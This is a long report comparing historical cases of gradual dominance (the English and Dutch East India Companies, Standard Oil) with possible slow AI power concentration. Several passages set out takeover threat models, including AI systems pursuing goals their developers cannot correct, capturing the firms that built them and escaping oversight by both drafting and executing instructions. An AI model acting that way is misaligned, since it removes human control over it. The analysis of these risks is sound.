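# Historical cases of gradual hegemony and what they suggest about slow AI dominance

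## The question, its terms and the cases

Gradual hegemony is dominance that an actor builds over years or decades, through many small gains rather than a single leap in capability. Trading companies, industrial monopolies, empires and platform firms have all achieved it, and most later lost it. Their histories are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, lead in a technology that may keep improving for years. Industry experts disagree about whether one of these companies could turn its lead into lasting control.

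### The dispute of August 2026

The disagreement came into the open on 14 August 2026, on the technology podcast All-In. Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Atreides Management, was talking about Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Several people he trusted, Baker said, had told him of a remark by its chief executive, Dario Amodei: Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point", in the wording that Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports. ("Private" here means outside state ownership. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic* page.)

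Baker relayed this forecast secondhand and did not believe it himself. 瓦砾村夫 (2026), in *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*, translated much of the exchange into Chinese, including Baker's aside that he probably would not take that bet because Anthropic was a long way from recovering rockets. In the scenario Baker described, Anthropic would be the only company left, though governments would also survive.

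Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* quotes a reply on X from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who called the story "completely false". Douglas wrote that whoever told Baker this was lying, and that the same people liked to say Anthropic had no durable advantage over its competitors and then, a sentence later, that it might be the last company left. He added that concentration of economic power was one of Anthropic's biggest worries and that governments should not let any company have so much influence. He conceded that capitalism would become very strange once AI matched people in every area. Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer, called Baker's claim "complete and utter nonsense".

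Amodei answered on Saturday 15 August, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026). He objected to Baker's claim that society could either concentrate AI in a few chosen hands through regulation or distribute it widely, calling this "a false choice". He argued that some rules hold back the leaders and spare the challengers, such as California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI that Anthropic supported, which exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million. He did not mention the alleged remark, as the podcast's co-host David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, soon pointed out.

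In the same post, Amodei conceded that AI is structurally "a technology that tends to concentrate power", independently of regulation. He attributed this to the scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves regularly as its developers use more computing power and data. He thought open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help a little but shift power towards whoever owns the most chips. A month later, the journalist Rupar (2026) posted a clip in which Amodei said it had "always been very strange" that a private company was building this technology.

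No one has said on the record that they heard the original remark. It is therefore weak evidence about what Amodei believes, and it is no evidence about whether such a thing could happen. On whether it could happen, Baker appealed to history, noting that nobody has ever taken over the world. He wanted as many AI systems in the world as possible, each checking the others.

### The question

If AI improves over years and several developers stay roughly level throughout, can one actor still gain lasting control?

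The second half of that supposition fits 2026 fairly well. In July, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of their cost (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI #192* (2026), Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, and it topped a widely watched benchmark index only two weeks after the company's previous model, though customers could not yet use it.

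When progress is sudden, one developer could become dominant by getting far ahead before anyone else can react. Slow progress gives rivals time at every stage to copy the leader's methods, hire its staff, form alliances or ask a government to step in. For this reason, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an online essay, argues that a transition lasting ten years is much less likely to produce a hegemon than one lasting under four. But some companies and states rose slowly, in full view of their rivals, and still came to dominate them.

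### The terms

A hegemon is an actor so much stronger than the others in its system that no rival, and no coalition of rivals, can effectively constrain it. The essay on the Baker exchange uses nearly the same definition for an AI hegemon. Because the definition includes coalitions, being the strongest single actor is not enough. Whether an actor is a hegemon also depends on where one draws the edge of the system. Standard Oil, the American oil company of the late nineteenth century, was a hegemon within the refining business but not within a system that includes the United States government.

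A takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI that far exceeds it. A fast takeoff happens in days or weeks, perhaps a few months, and one developer may pull away before the others can respond. A slow takeoff takes years, with continuous progress shared among several developers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to establish these terms, used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting a few years. Most later writers on AI call a takeoff that takes years slow, and this report follows them.

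Some forecasters now expect very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written in November for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Slow takeoff is therefore an assumption behind the question, not a prediction.

Decisive strategic advantage, also Bostrom's term, means a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow complete world domination. An actor can have this advantage and decline to use it, and any company that dominates a single market is a hegemon without it. The question about gradual dominance is partly whether a series of ordinary advantages can add up to a decisive one.

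Lock-in is a state in which those in control can no longer be displaced. Dominance can exist without lock-in, though the two are often confused. Rome dominated the Mediterranean for centuries and still fell. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs make lock-in part of their definition. AI must help a small group gain power, the group must use that power to disempower most people, and the resulting order must sustain itself so well that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Their account also allows for a slow route, in which a laboratory or country gains its lead gradually, with each gain reinforcing the next, and needs no sudden breakthrough.

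AI might make the last condition come true by removing several of the things that used to bring rulers down. Stead and Hobbs mention that heads of state depend on generals and officials, that the cooperation of workers and soldiers has value, and that leaders die. A ruler with loyal AI systems might need fewer of these people, and values built into those systems could outlast the person who chose them. No regime has yet tested this argument.

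The last two terms come from forecasting. A reference class is a set of past cases judged similar enough to a new one to base a forecast on, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. Baker's observation that nobody has taken over the world gives a base rate of zero for the class of everyone who might have tried. The base rate of market dominance among companies that led a new industry early on would be very different, so the forecast depends heavily on which class one picks.

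### Who might dominate, and how much

Three kinds of actor could become hegemonic through AI. A company could do it by selling or using the best systems, which would leave control with its executives and owners. A state could do it through its own projects or its authority over the companies on its territory. An AI system could also do it while acting for itself, pursuing goals its developers did not intend and cannot correct.

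The three kinds of hegemon need separate treatment because the same force can affect them differently. Antitrust law can break up a company, but it does little to restrain the state that enforces it. An AI system acting for itself has no shareholders and no founder who will grow old. History includes many dominant companies and states but no AI system that ruled anything, so every comparison with the third kind is an extrapolation from human organisations.

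In practice the three may blend. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concedes that there is no clear line between humans concentrating power through AI and AI systems concentrating it for themselves. Its fictional scenario also mixes a company with a state. An American developer called Apex automates AI research in 2029, with competitors only months behind. The government, afraid of China, merges the country's AI projects under a council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's software. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. By 2035 the executives could seize the council, but they don't need to, because their systems already draft and assess its proposals. The scenario starts with explosive AI progress, but the political change takes six years and involves no coup.

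In the comments under *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a reader doubted that a fast transition would leave a government in charge, and thought the winner might not be human "in any sense". The essay's author replied that the contest between company and government was still open, and that if the top developers stayed level with one another, the most likely hegemon was a mixture of parts of the United States government and a few critical groups of developers. The author agreed that a faster transition favours the company. By the same reasoning, the state, or some alliance with it, is a stronger candidate when the transition is slow.

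Dominance also varies in scale, from a market to a region to the world, and each step up removes a class of opponents. A company that dominates a market still faces the government that makes the market's laws. A regional hegemon has no superior in its region but may face outside powers, and a world hegemon faces nobody. The remark that Baker passed on describes an odd case by this measure, because the company has won every market at once while governments still exist. Those governments could tax it, regulate it or take it over. Baker said that a few months earlier he had seen nationalisation as the main risk to Anthropic.

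### Where things stand now

At present nobody is near the top of that scale. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. The United States is close to a quarter, and has been slightly above it in some recent years at market exchange rates. For companies, 80,000 Hours uses Walmart, the largest by revenue, whose $680 billion is about 0.6% of the world output of $110 trillion. This overstates Walmart's share, because its revenue includes everything it pays to suppliers, whereas figures for national output count only the value that each business adds.

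Anthropic is much smaller and has grown much faster. By Benzinga's figures, its annualised revenue rose about fivefold in five months, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. Kahn cites a report of $65 billion in August, a further rise of nearly 40% in about three months. That is roughly 0.06% of world output, so revenue would have to grow about seventeenfold to reach 1%. The company's reported forecast for 2028, $190 billion to $200 billion, would be less than 0.2% of today's world economy.

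However, a few companies already dominate individual markets in the AI supply chain. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity.

### The cases

The seven historical cases range from dominance over one industry to dominance over much of a continent. Their starting dates are partly judgement calls. Rome existed for centuries before it dominated anyone, so its entry begins with its first major conquest, and Qin's begins with the reforms that made it strong. Standard Oil took about ten years to go from start to peak, while Rome took about five hundred. Qin took 135 years to unite China, and its dynasty lasted fifteen years after that.

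None of the seven dominated the whole world, but all of them succeeded to some degree. They are useful for studying how dominance grows and ends, but they cannot be used to estimate how often attempts succeed, because they leave out the many companies and states that tried and failed.

| Case | Kind of actor and field of dominance | Start | Peak | End or present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English East India Company | Company; the Indian subcontinent | Royal charter, 1600 | First half of the 19th century, as ruler or overlord of most of India | British Crown took over its territories in 1858; dissolution in 1874 |
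| Standard Oil | Company; oil refining in the United States | Incorporation in Ohio, 1870 | From about 1880, with around 90% of US refining | Break-up after a Supreme Court ruling, 1911 |
| Bell System | Company; telephone service in the United States | First Bell company, 1877 | Mid-20th century, with over 80% of US telephones | Break-up in 1984, under a settlement with the US government |
| Google | Company; web search in most countries | Foundation, 1998 | Since about 2010, with roughly nine in ten searches worldwide | Still dominant in search; a US judge ruled in 2024 that it had kept its monopoly illegally, and in 2025 declined to break it up |
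| Rome | State; the Mediterranean and western Europe | Conquest of the neighbouring city of Veii, traditionally 396 BC | Greatest extent, AD 117 | End of the western empire in 476 and of the eastern in 1453 |
| Qin | State; the rival Chinese kingdoms | Reforms of the minister Shang Yang, from about 356 BC | Unification of China, 221 BC | Fall of the dynasty, 206 BC |
| Industrial Britain | State; world manufacturing and sea trade | Second half of the 18th century | About 1880, with over a fifth of world manufacturing | US manufacturing ahead by 1900, German by 1913 |

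## How trading companies became rulers

The English East India Company traded in Asia for a century and a half before it governed much more than a few ports. It then became the strongest power in India in only about sixty years. It used its army to win tax revenue, which it spent on more soldiers.

### A monopoly and its forts

On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I chartered a group of London merchants as the East India Company and barred other English subjects from trading east of the Cape of Good Hope. This monopoly mattered because trade with Asia had high fixed costs. A voyage out and back took well over a year, and the merchants had to pay for ships, warehouses and guards before they sold anything. With no English competitor to undercut them, they could recover those costs when they sold their goods in London. The monopoly was worth little in Asia, where the Company competed with Portuguese,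 Dutch and later French traders and needed local rulers' permission to do business.

The Company's agents had to store goods between sailing seasons, so they looked for places they could defend. In the late 1630s, a young employee called Francis Day sailed along India's south-eastern coast looking for a site near the weaving centres (The Week, *From East India Company to Big Tech*, 2025). Day chose what became Madras, and the Company built a fort there. It acquired Bombay in 1668 and settled at Calcutta in 1690.

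The Company had forts, but it was not yet a power. In the 1680s it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and lost. The emperor Aurangzeb let its merchants resume business after they apologised and paid a fine.

The Mughal empire began to disintegrate within a few years of Aurangzeb's death in 1707. In *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, the economic historian Tirthankar Roy (2010) describes how former Mughal governors became rulers in their own right in rich provinces such as Bengal, with plenty of revenue but weak armies. Poorer regions produced military states, above all the Maratha confederacy in the west and later Mysore in the south, which sent armies to demand tribute. Rich provinces often paid one army to keep a worse one away. Roy calls this a market for protection, and the Company eventually began selling protection too.

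According to the National Army Museum, the English East India Company had only a handful of guards at its trading posts until the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India. The French company drilled Indian infantry in the European manner and lent them to claimants in disputed successions in return for money and land revenue. The English company soon copied the method.

### Bengal, 1757 to 1765

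Bengal was the richest province. In 1756 the young Siraj ud-Daula inherited it from his grandfather, against the wishes of other family members. He quarrelled with the Company over its fortifications and captured Calcutta. The Company sent Robert Clive from Madras to recover the city, which he did in January 1757. By then several of the new ruler's people wanted to be rid of him, including Mir Jafar, a senior commander, and the Jagat Seths, the leading bankers. Clive agreed to help them put Mir Jafar on the throne in return for payment.

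The Company and Bengal's army fought at Plassey in June. By Roy's figures, about 3,000 Company troops, 900 of them European, faced 50,000 on the Bengal side, but much of the larger army stood still because its commanders had changed sides in advance. Roy quotes another historian who called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". The Company gained about £2.5 million from the victory, and Clive personally gained another £234,000.

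According to Counterview (2019), the historian William Dalrymple sees support from Indian financiers as a major reason for the Company's success. Roy is sceptical, and thinks bankers back regimes that already look stable. That may well be true of later decades, but it is less convincing for 1757, when the Company had no provincial taxes to offer as security and the Jagat Seths were taking a real risk.

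The Company kept the throne of Bengal and chose who sat on it. When Mir Jafar could not pay what he had promised, the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. Mir Qasim wanted to govern for himself. He rebuilt the army, tried to regain control of the province's taxes and trade, and allied with the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam. The Company defeated them at Buxar in 1764, this time without arranging the result beforehand. The National Army Museum puts the forces at around 7,000 Company troops against nearly 40,000 men.

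In August 1765 the defeated Mughal emperor dismissed his revenue officials in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa and gave their work to the Company, which on paper became an official of his empire. Globeistan's *The East India Company* quotes the order, which addressed the new tax collectors as "our faithful servants and sincere well-wishers".

Very few people ran all this. Dalrymple writes in *The East India Company* (2015) that 250 clerks effectively governed Bengal in those years, backed by 20,000 locally recruited soldiers. In an August 2026 essay reprinted by DT Next, he adds that the London head office had as few as 35 staff for much of the century.

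### Taxes and soldiers

Over the next few decades, the Company's army and revenue both grew. The revenue figures below and the troop numbers for 1757 and 1832 come from Roy. The other two troop totals are sums of the Company's three regional armies, using figures from an encyclopedia article, *Indian Army*.

| Date | Company troops | Company revenue in India |
|---|---|---|
| 1757 | 3,000 (at Plassey only) | No provincial taxes |
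| 1763–65 | About 18,000 | About £3 million |
| 1800–05 | About 155,000 | £8 million |
| 1818–32 | 130,000 (in 1832) | £13 million (in 1818) |

Dalrymple's essay gives a higher figure of 200,000 men by 1803, roughly twice the size of the British army. By either figure, the force had grown at least eightfold in forty years. Most of the soldiers were Indian.

Meanwhile the Company's rivals were getting poorer. Roy estimates that the Mughal provinces together yielded £38 million in revenue around 1707, and that all the remaining Indian states together had between £14 million and £21 million in 1800. Part of the fall came from lost territory, and the rest from how these states paid for war. An Indian ruler typically gave a commander the right to tax a district, and the commander used the proceeds to raise soldiers. This saved the ruler cash at first but reduced his revenue every year afterward.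 After enough wars, the commanders controlled much of the money and many of the soldiers, and they could stay at home or leave the field when a battle went badly.

The Company took taxing power away from local strongmen instead. Its reforms, completed in 1793, gave Bengal's landlords secure titles that they could sell and defend in court. In exchange, the landlords owed a fixed tax, and the Company auctioned the land of those who failed to pay. Within a few years, the old military families had disappeared from the landlord class. Twenty-five years after the takeover, Bengal's revenue was more than £5 million, up from nearly £2 million under its last independent rulers. The increase came from the Company taking a larger share from the landlords, not from the land producing more.

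The Company spent most of this revenue on war. In 1796–97 the army absorbed about 81% of revenue, and the Company still had to borrow. Its debt rose from 120% of annual revenue in 1793 to over 300% in 1809. About 90% of the war finance came from within India, much of it lent by Indian savers, although loans in London cost half as much. Awadh, a neighbouring state that had become a dependent ally after Buxar, also helped fund the Company. In the late 1780s it paid about three-quarters of its own revenue for protection, which left little for an army of its own.

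Roy doubts that better weapons and drill decided the Company's later wars, although they are the more familiar explanation for its success and the National Army Museum credits them for victories such as Buxar. By the time of the later wars, Indian rulers were hiring European officers on a large scale and casting cannon under European supervision, so the gap in military technique was closing during the decades when the Company pulled ahead. Its rivals could copy an infantry battalion in a few years, but copying the tax system that funded it would have required taking power back from the commanders they depended on.

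But the cycle was not self-sustaining at first. A famine in 1770 killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people and wiped out some of the early gains in revenue. Two years later the Company ran out of money, and in 1773 the British government lent it £1.4 million. Without that loan, the Company might have gone bankrupt after eight years of collecting taxes.

### Why the Indian states did not combine

Even then the Indian states together were much stronger than the Company, and around 1780 they came close to using that combined strength against it. The Marathas, Mysore, Hyderabad and the Bhonsles, a Maratha family that ruled much of central India, agreed to fight the Company at the same time. In September 1780 Haidar Ali of Mysore destroyed a Company force near Madras. A Lowy Institute review of one of Dalrymple's books cites this moment as evidence that the Company's success was far from inevitable.

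The Company broke up the alliance one member at a time. It gave the ruler of Hyderabad the district of Guntur, and he left the alliance. The Bhonsles let the Company's troops cross their territory to relieve Madras. An attack in the north led Mahadji Shinde, the strongest Maratha commander, to negotiate, and the Marathas made peace in 1782. Mysore fought on alone until 1784. The French commander in India, the Marquis de Bussy, still hoped in 1783 to unite the three powers against the English. But Rajmohan Gandhi writes in *Modern South India* that the three were not interested in allying with one another. The ruler of Hyderabad had even lobbied the Mughal emperor not to recognise Haidar's son, Tipu Sultan, as ruler of Mysore.

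In *Commitment and Conquest* (2009), the economists Mandar Oak and Anand Swamy argue that Indian rulers did not unite against the Company because its promises were more credible than those the Indian states made to each other. Military strength helped the Company, but it could also have driven everyone else into a coalition. A ruler deciding whether to ally with the Company or against it had to consider which partner would keep its word. Historians have usually blamed short-sightedness, but Oak and Swamy think the rulers understood their position quite well. In the more cautious 2010 version of the paper, they accept the Company's strength and the Indian states' mutual distrust as correct but incomplete explanations.

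*Myopia or strategic behavior?* (Oak and Swamy, 2012) draws its best evidence from the war against Tipu Sultan that began in 1790, in which the Marathas and Hyderabad fought on the Company's side. It examines the negotiations beforehand and traces the allies' confidence to Pitt's India Act of 1784, in which the British Parliament limited the Company's freedom to start wars without provocation. In 1787 the chief Maratha minister offered a defensive alliance against Tipu. The governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, had to decline this valuable offer because the act forbade such an alliance until Tipu broke his commitments or showed open hostility. Two years later Tipu attacked one of the Company's allies, which freed Cornwallis to accept. Tipu lost half his territory in 1792.

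This explains 1790 well, but it can't explain most of the 33 years between Plassey and that war, because the act did not yet exist. The restraint also didn't last. A more aggressive governor-general arrived in 1798 and brought Hyderabad under the Company's protection that year. Tipu died defending his capital in 1799, and the Company defeated the Marathas in wars that began in 1803 and 1817. By 1818 no coalition of Indian states could have constrained the Company, which made it a hegemon within India. Each ally may have chosen sensibly at the time. The Marathas helped to weaken Tipu, a dangerous neighbour, in 1792, but when they had to fight the Company themselves in 1803, he was dead and Mysore could no longer help them.

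Parliament passed the act to hold the Company back, and by making it a more trustworthy ally, the act also helped it to expand.

### The Dutch spice islands

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, instead gained its dominance by taking control of the spice supply by force. Nutmeg and mace grew only on the Banda Islands, a tiny group in what is now eastern Indonesia, and cloves only on a handful of islands to the north. Whoever held the islands could set the price in Europe. In 1621 the company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, conquered the Bandas. His soldiers killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants, and the company brought in enslaved workers to tend the nutmeg trees. It confined clove growing to Ambon and its neighbouring islands, and sent expeditions to cut down clove trees everywhere else.

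This was a cheap way to control a world market, because it needed only a few garrisons and patrols. But it left limited room for growth, because Europeans would buy only so much nutmeg. By about 1700, Indian cloth, which the Dutch could not monopolise, made up more of the company's cargoes than fine spices did. The Dutch still carried about 72% of the seaborne trade around the Cape of Good Hope in the 1710s, by Dalrymple's figures, but their spice profits did not lead to ever larger territories as Bengal's taxes did for the English.

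The Dutch company's monopoly on nutmeg and cloves lasted until its rivals obtained the plants. Around 1770 a French official, Pierre Poivre, had seedlings smuggled to Mauritius, and the British planted more elsewhere after they occupied the Spice Islands in 1796. By then the Dutch company was bankrupt, and its charter lapsed at the end of 1799.

### The comparison with AI companies

Several writers now see the English East India Company as a forerunner of today's technology firms. The political scientist Allison Stanger made the case in a 2025 essay, *The AI Raj*, which (Roughly) Daily's *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom* quotes at length. Stanger describes a ratchet in which each success justified the next transfer of authority to the Company. The charter of 1600 allowed only trading posts, negotiation and self-defence. By 1677 the Company could mint money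 for the Crown, and by 1765 it was collecting the taxes of about 20 million people. Stanger thinks AI companies are following the same course in months. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk ran for the Trump administration in early 2025. Its staff began with access to federal payment systems to look for waste, and within weeks they could reportedly alter government databases.

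The sequence is broadly right. According to Dalrymple's essay, the charter permitted colonies and war from the beginning, but the wide powers to make war came in later charters, from 1661 on. Stanger's claim that few contemporaries noticed the change is harder to accept. Indian rulers noticed it and fought the Company repeatedly. For at least thirty years after Plassey, mainstream politicians in Britain condemned conquest as contrary to a trading company's interests, according to a historian whom Roy quotes. The change continued even though people saw it and many objected. This casts more doubt on the hope that slow change gives society time to react than if nobody had noticed.

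The comparison is weakest on force and money. The Company had its own army and, after 1765, its own taxes. Bengal's landlords lost their land if they did not pay. An AI company can use its growing revenue to buy more chips and build better models, which bring in more revenue, but its customers can cancel. The Company also rose inside a collapsing empire that had defeated it when the empire still functioned. The leading AI companies are based in the United States and China, whose governments are not collapsing. Musk left government after about four months, and the programme he had run belonged to the president who created it.

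Dalrymple also draws the comparison, and gives evidence for and against it. In 2022 Musk declined to enable his Starlink satellite service near Russian-occupied Crimea, reportedly frustrating a Ukrainian naval drone operation. This was a private decision about a war, like those the Company's directors used to make. But Dalrymple also describes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes because it would not support mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department declared the company a risk to the supply chain. Anthropic responded with a lawsuit, whereas the East India Company fought and defeated Mir Qasim when he tried to take back control of Bengal.

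Stanger's more recent writing relies less on conquest and more on dependence. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) objects that the same firm trains a model, owns the machines it runs on and can rewrite the terms of use, while users cannot take their accumulated history to a competitor. Dependence describes the power of AI companies better than conquest does. Parts of the industry also resemble the Dutch company more than the English one. TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips, somewhat as the Dutch company had on nutmeg from the Banda Islands, and its position is safe as long as nobody else manages to produce them.

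Oak and Swamy's finding may also apply to AI. An AI company that accepts legal limits on its conduct becomes a safer partner, so governments and other firms may come to depend on it more than they would on an unregulated rival. Such limits may not restrict how large the company grows, though this is not a reason to oppose them.

### Taking over from within

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, disputes the assumption made so far that a company would have to overpower a state. Small organisations often gain control of large ones, he writes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He imagines a corporation taking over the United States government through lobbying and activism enhanced by technology "and maybe some skullduggery", rather than by war. He was answering a critic who found a decisive advantage plausible for major nations but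 not for companies, a distinction that matters much less if a company can capture a major nation.

Plassey strongly supports his argument. The Company won a province whose army was more than fifteen times the size of its own force, because the province's commander and bankers wanted a different ruler and thought they could use the Company to get one. Afterwards it governed through the existing throne and tax offices, with Indian soldiers and a few hundred clerks. To gain control, the Company only had to be the most useful ally in a quarrel among the people who already ran Bengal, not more powerful than the whole province.

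The Company also had influence at home for a time. According to Dalrymple's essay, around 40% of members of Parliament owned Company shares, and more than a fifth of its directors sat in Parliament at some point. When the Company failed in 1772, many of the legislators who had to decide on a rescue were its investors. Parliament later took control of the Company step by step. The Company's army was in India, so in London it could rely only on its shareholders and political allies.

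That difference is the main difficulty for Kokotajlo's argument. The Company gained power in Bengal through intrigue but kept it by winning the Battle of Buxar. Mir Qasim owed his throne to the Company but turned against it within three years, as anyone might if someone else were exercising the powers of their office. A company that captured a modern government by influence would sooner or later face a similar challenge, perhaps from a newly elected president, and would need a way to survive the attempt to dismiss it.

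An AI company might not need an army to hold power over a government that depended on it. If officials could no longer collect taxes, run the armed forces or draft laws without one company's systems, they could not drop the company without losing their ability to govern. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, the fictional developer Apex reaches roughly this position by supplying the governing council's software. The United States was not in that position when its president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models, because the government had other suppliers.

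Kokotajlo usually also assumes that AI systems have already taken over the company that built or bought them. Bengal has no real parallel. The nearest is Clive and his colleagues, who worked many months' sailing from their directors and used the Company's power to make private fortunes. But there were only a few of them, and the directors could recall them and Parliament could question them. An AI system that both drafted the directors' instructions and carried them out would be harder to catch.

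## How industrial monopolies won their markets

In 1870, Standard Oil was one of between 100 and 200 American oil refiners and had about 10% of the business. By 1879, the company and its allies refined 90% to 95% of the country's oil. Both market shares come from the record of the trial that later broke the company up. McGee (1958) searched that record in *Predatory Price Cutting* for evidence of how Standard had grown. The company grew mainly by buying its rivals, and economists still disagree about why so many of them sold.

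### From a tenth of the market to nine-tenths

Oil refiners mainly sold kerosene for lamps, which almost anyone could make. As late as 1883, two partners opened a refinery in Cleveland with $8,000 to $10,000. Too many people opened refineries, and margins were thin. A refiner in 1871 made at least 1¼ cents on a gallon that sold for 24¼ cents, according to *The Price of Oil*, a chapter of the journalist Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil. Refiners tried to form associations to keep prices up, but these collapsed whenever some members broke the agreement.

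John D. Rockefeller, who ran Standard, bought the other refiners instead of bargaining with them. In 1871 and 1872 he acquired at least 17 refineries in Cleveland. After he gained control of the city, he had a third of national refining, according to American Heritage's *1870s Standard Oil* (2025). Standard eventually bought 123 refineries, dismantled at least 75 of them, and produced far more oil than before at only 20 sites.

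Large refineries cost less to build per barrel of capacity. Vernon, in *The Standard Oil Story?*, estimates that doubling a refinery's capacity raised its building cost by only about half, which cut the cost per barrel by a quarter. The two partners' refinery in Cleveland could process 200 barrels a day. By 1908 Standard's plant at Whiting, Indiana, could process at least 25,000. But Standard had won most of the market ten years before it began building Whiting, so its largest plants were partly a result of its dominance. Some small refiners also did well against it. Argand, for example, earned about $35,000 a year on an initial investment of $50,000.

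Most oil travelled by rail, and this gave large shippers another advantage. A railway's track and stations cost the same whether its trains are full or empty, so the lines serving the oil region competed for big, steady customers by offering secret discounts, called rebates. The New York Assembly's *Report of the Special Committee on Railroads* reprints a contract that Standard signed in April 1874 with the Erie Railway and a connecting line. The railways promised enough cars for the refineries Standard already owned and "any others they may hereafter control or own". A refinery that joined Standard could therefore count on transport. Lewis Emery, an independent refiner, testified that his firm had trouble getting empty cars, although McGee points out that shortages were common.

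Pipelines later became more important than railways. The early ones carried oil only from the wells to the nearest station, and by 1876 Standard's directors and leading shareholders owned about 40% of those in the Pennsylvania oil region. In 1879 an independent company, Tidewater, began pumping crude over the Allegheny Mountains. Tarbell's chapter *The Fight for the Seaboard Pipe-Line* describes the independent refiners on the coast who were waiting for Tidewater's oil. Standard responded by building its own long-distance pipelines, and in 1883 the two companies agreed to divide the traffic, with Standard getting 88.5%.

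Moving oil by pipeline cost much less than moving it by rail, but Standard Oil charged outsiders at least the rail rate to use its pipelines. *The Standard Oil Trust Continued* explains that only Standard benefited from the saving. Standard could build refineries close to the big cities and ports, while most independents had to stay near the oil fields and sell to the small areas around them.

### Why the rivals sold

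For decades the usual explanation for how industrial monopolies won their markets was predatory pricing, which means selling below cost until competitors give up and then raising prices again. The Supreme Court accepted this account in 1911, as did most historians. McGee, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought it made little sense.

His first objection was that a company needs monopoly profits in some places to pay for price wars in others, and Standard had none when it started with 10% of the market. His second was that a price war costs the dominant company more than its rivals. A company with 75% of a market sells three times as much as all its rivals together, so if everyone's costs are equal and it cuts the price below them, it loses about three times as much. The rivals can close temporarily and let it take the losses. Even if they go bankrupt, their plants remain, and somebody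 else can reopen them when the price rises. If the company buys its rivals instead, it can start earning monopoly profits at once and can afford to offer their owners a share.

McGee then read through the trial record, more than 11,000 pages of testimony and exhibits, looking for every refinery Standard was known to have bought. He found no case in which a price war had forced a refiner to sell. He also counted fewer than ten small kerosene dealers whose sale or disappearance seemed connected to local price cuts. Some refiners sold very profitably. David Reighard sold Standard one refinery in 1886 and two more together a few years later, one of them still unfinished. The later two had cost him between $200,000 and $250,000 each, and Standard paid over $1.2 million for the pair, mostly in its own certificates. He testified that the bonus was as much as he could have earned in 15 or 20 years.

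Reighard's success also exposes a gap in McGee's argument. If a monopolist always buys out its competitors, people will build refineries to sell to it. A reputation for starting price wars could discourage these builders and lower the price of the next refinery the monopolist buys. A price war may therefore be worthwhile even if it costs more than buying out one competitor, provided several other potential competitors are watching.

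A more basic objection, from Leslie (2012) in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, is that McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs. When a former employee described a price war and a current employee denied it, McGee treated the charge as unproven and then concluded that Standard had probably not used predatory pricing at all. Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, went back to the same trial record and found managers who admitted selling at a loss, including in Minnesota for most of 1903 and 1904. Their definition of predation is too broad, as Leslie concedes, because it would include an efficient company that undercut a rival without selling below cost. But some of the evidence meets the narrower definition, which requires selling below cost. A 1907 government report calculated that Standard's St. Louis subsidiary went from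 a profit of 2.4 cents a gallon to a loss of 1.3 cents in 1896, during an attack on new competitors.

A price war could also end in an agreement. In Boston, Standard fought a competitor called Cornplanter until the two divided the market, and within days the price of oil rose from 6.5 to 10 cents. McGee took the truce as a sign that there had been no predation. Leslie replies that cartels often use price wars to bring an unruly member into line.

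On this evidence, Standard probably sold below cost more often than McGee claimed, but he was probably right that it didn't win its monopoly by doing so. Most of the documented cases come from local kerosene sales in the 1890s and 1900s, when Standard had already dominated refining for over a decade.

Granitz and Klein (1996) argue in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* that the real monopoly in the oil industry of the 1870s was in transport, where new competitors could not easily enter, and that Standard Oil's role was to hold it together. The railways wanted to stop undercutting one another and agreed on how to divide the oil traffic, but each then had a reason to cheat by offering secret discounts. Standard shipped enough oil to prevent this. If one railway carried more than its agreed share, Standard moved some of its own oil to the others, so the railway gained nothing by cheating.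 In return, the railways charged other refiners more than they charged Standard. The higher rates raised those refiners' costs and kept new ones out, so Standard could buy the existing plants.

The main support for this theory is that Standard lost its power over prices whenever the railway cartel broke down, which would be strange if that power had come from efficient refining. The theory also fits Emery's recollection, 36 years later, that some of the owners who sold in Cleveland told him they had thought their case "hopeless", though this is hearsay.

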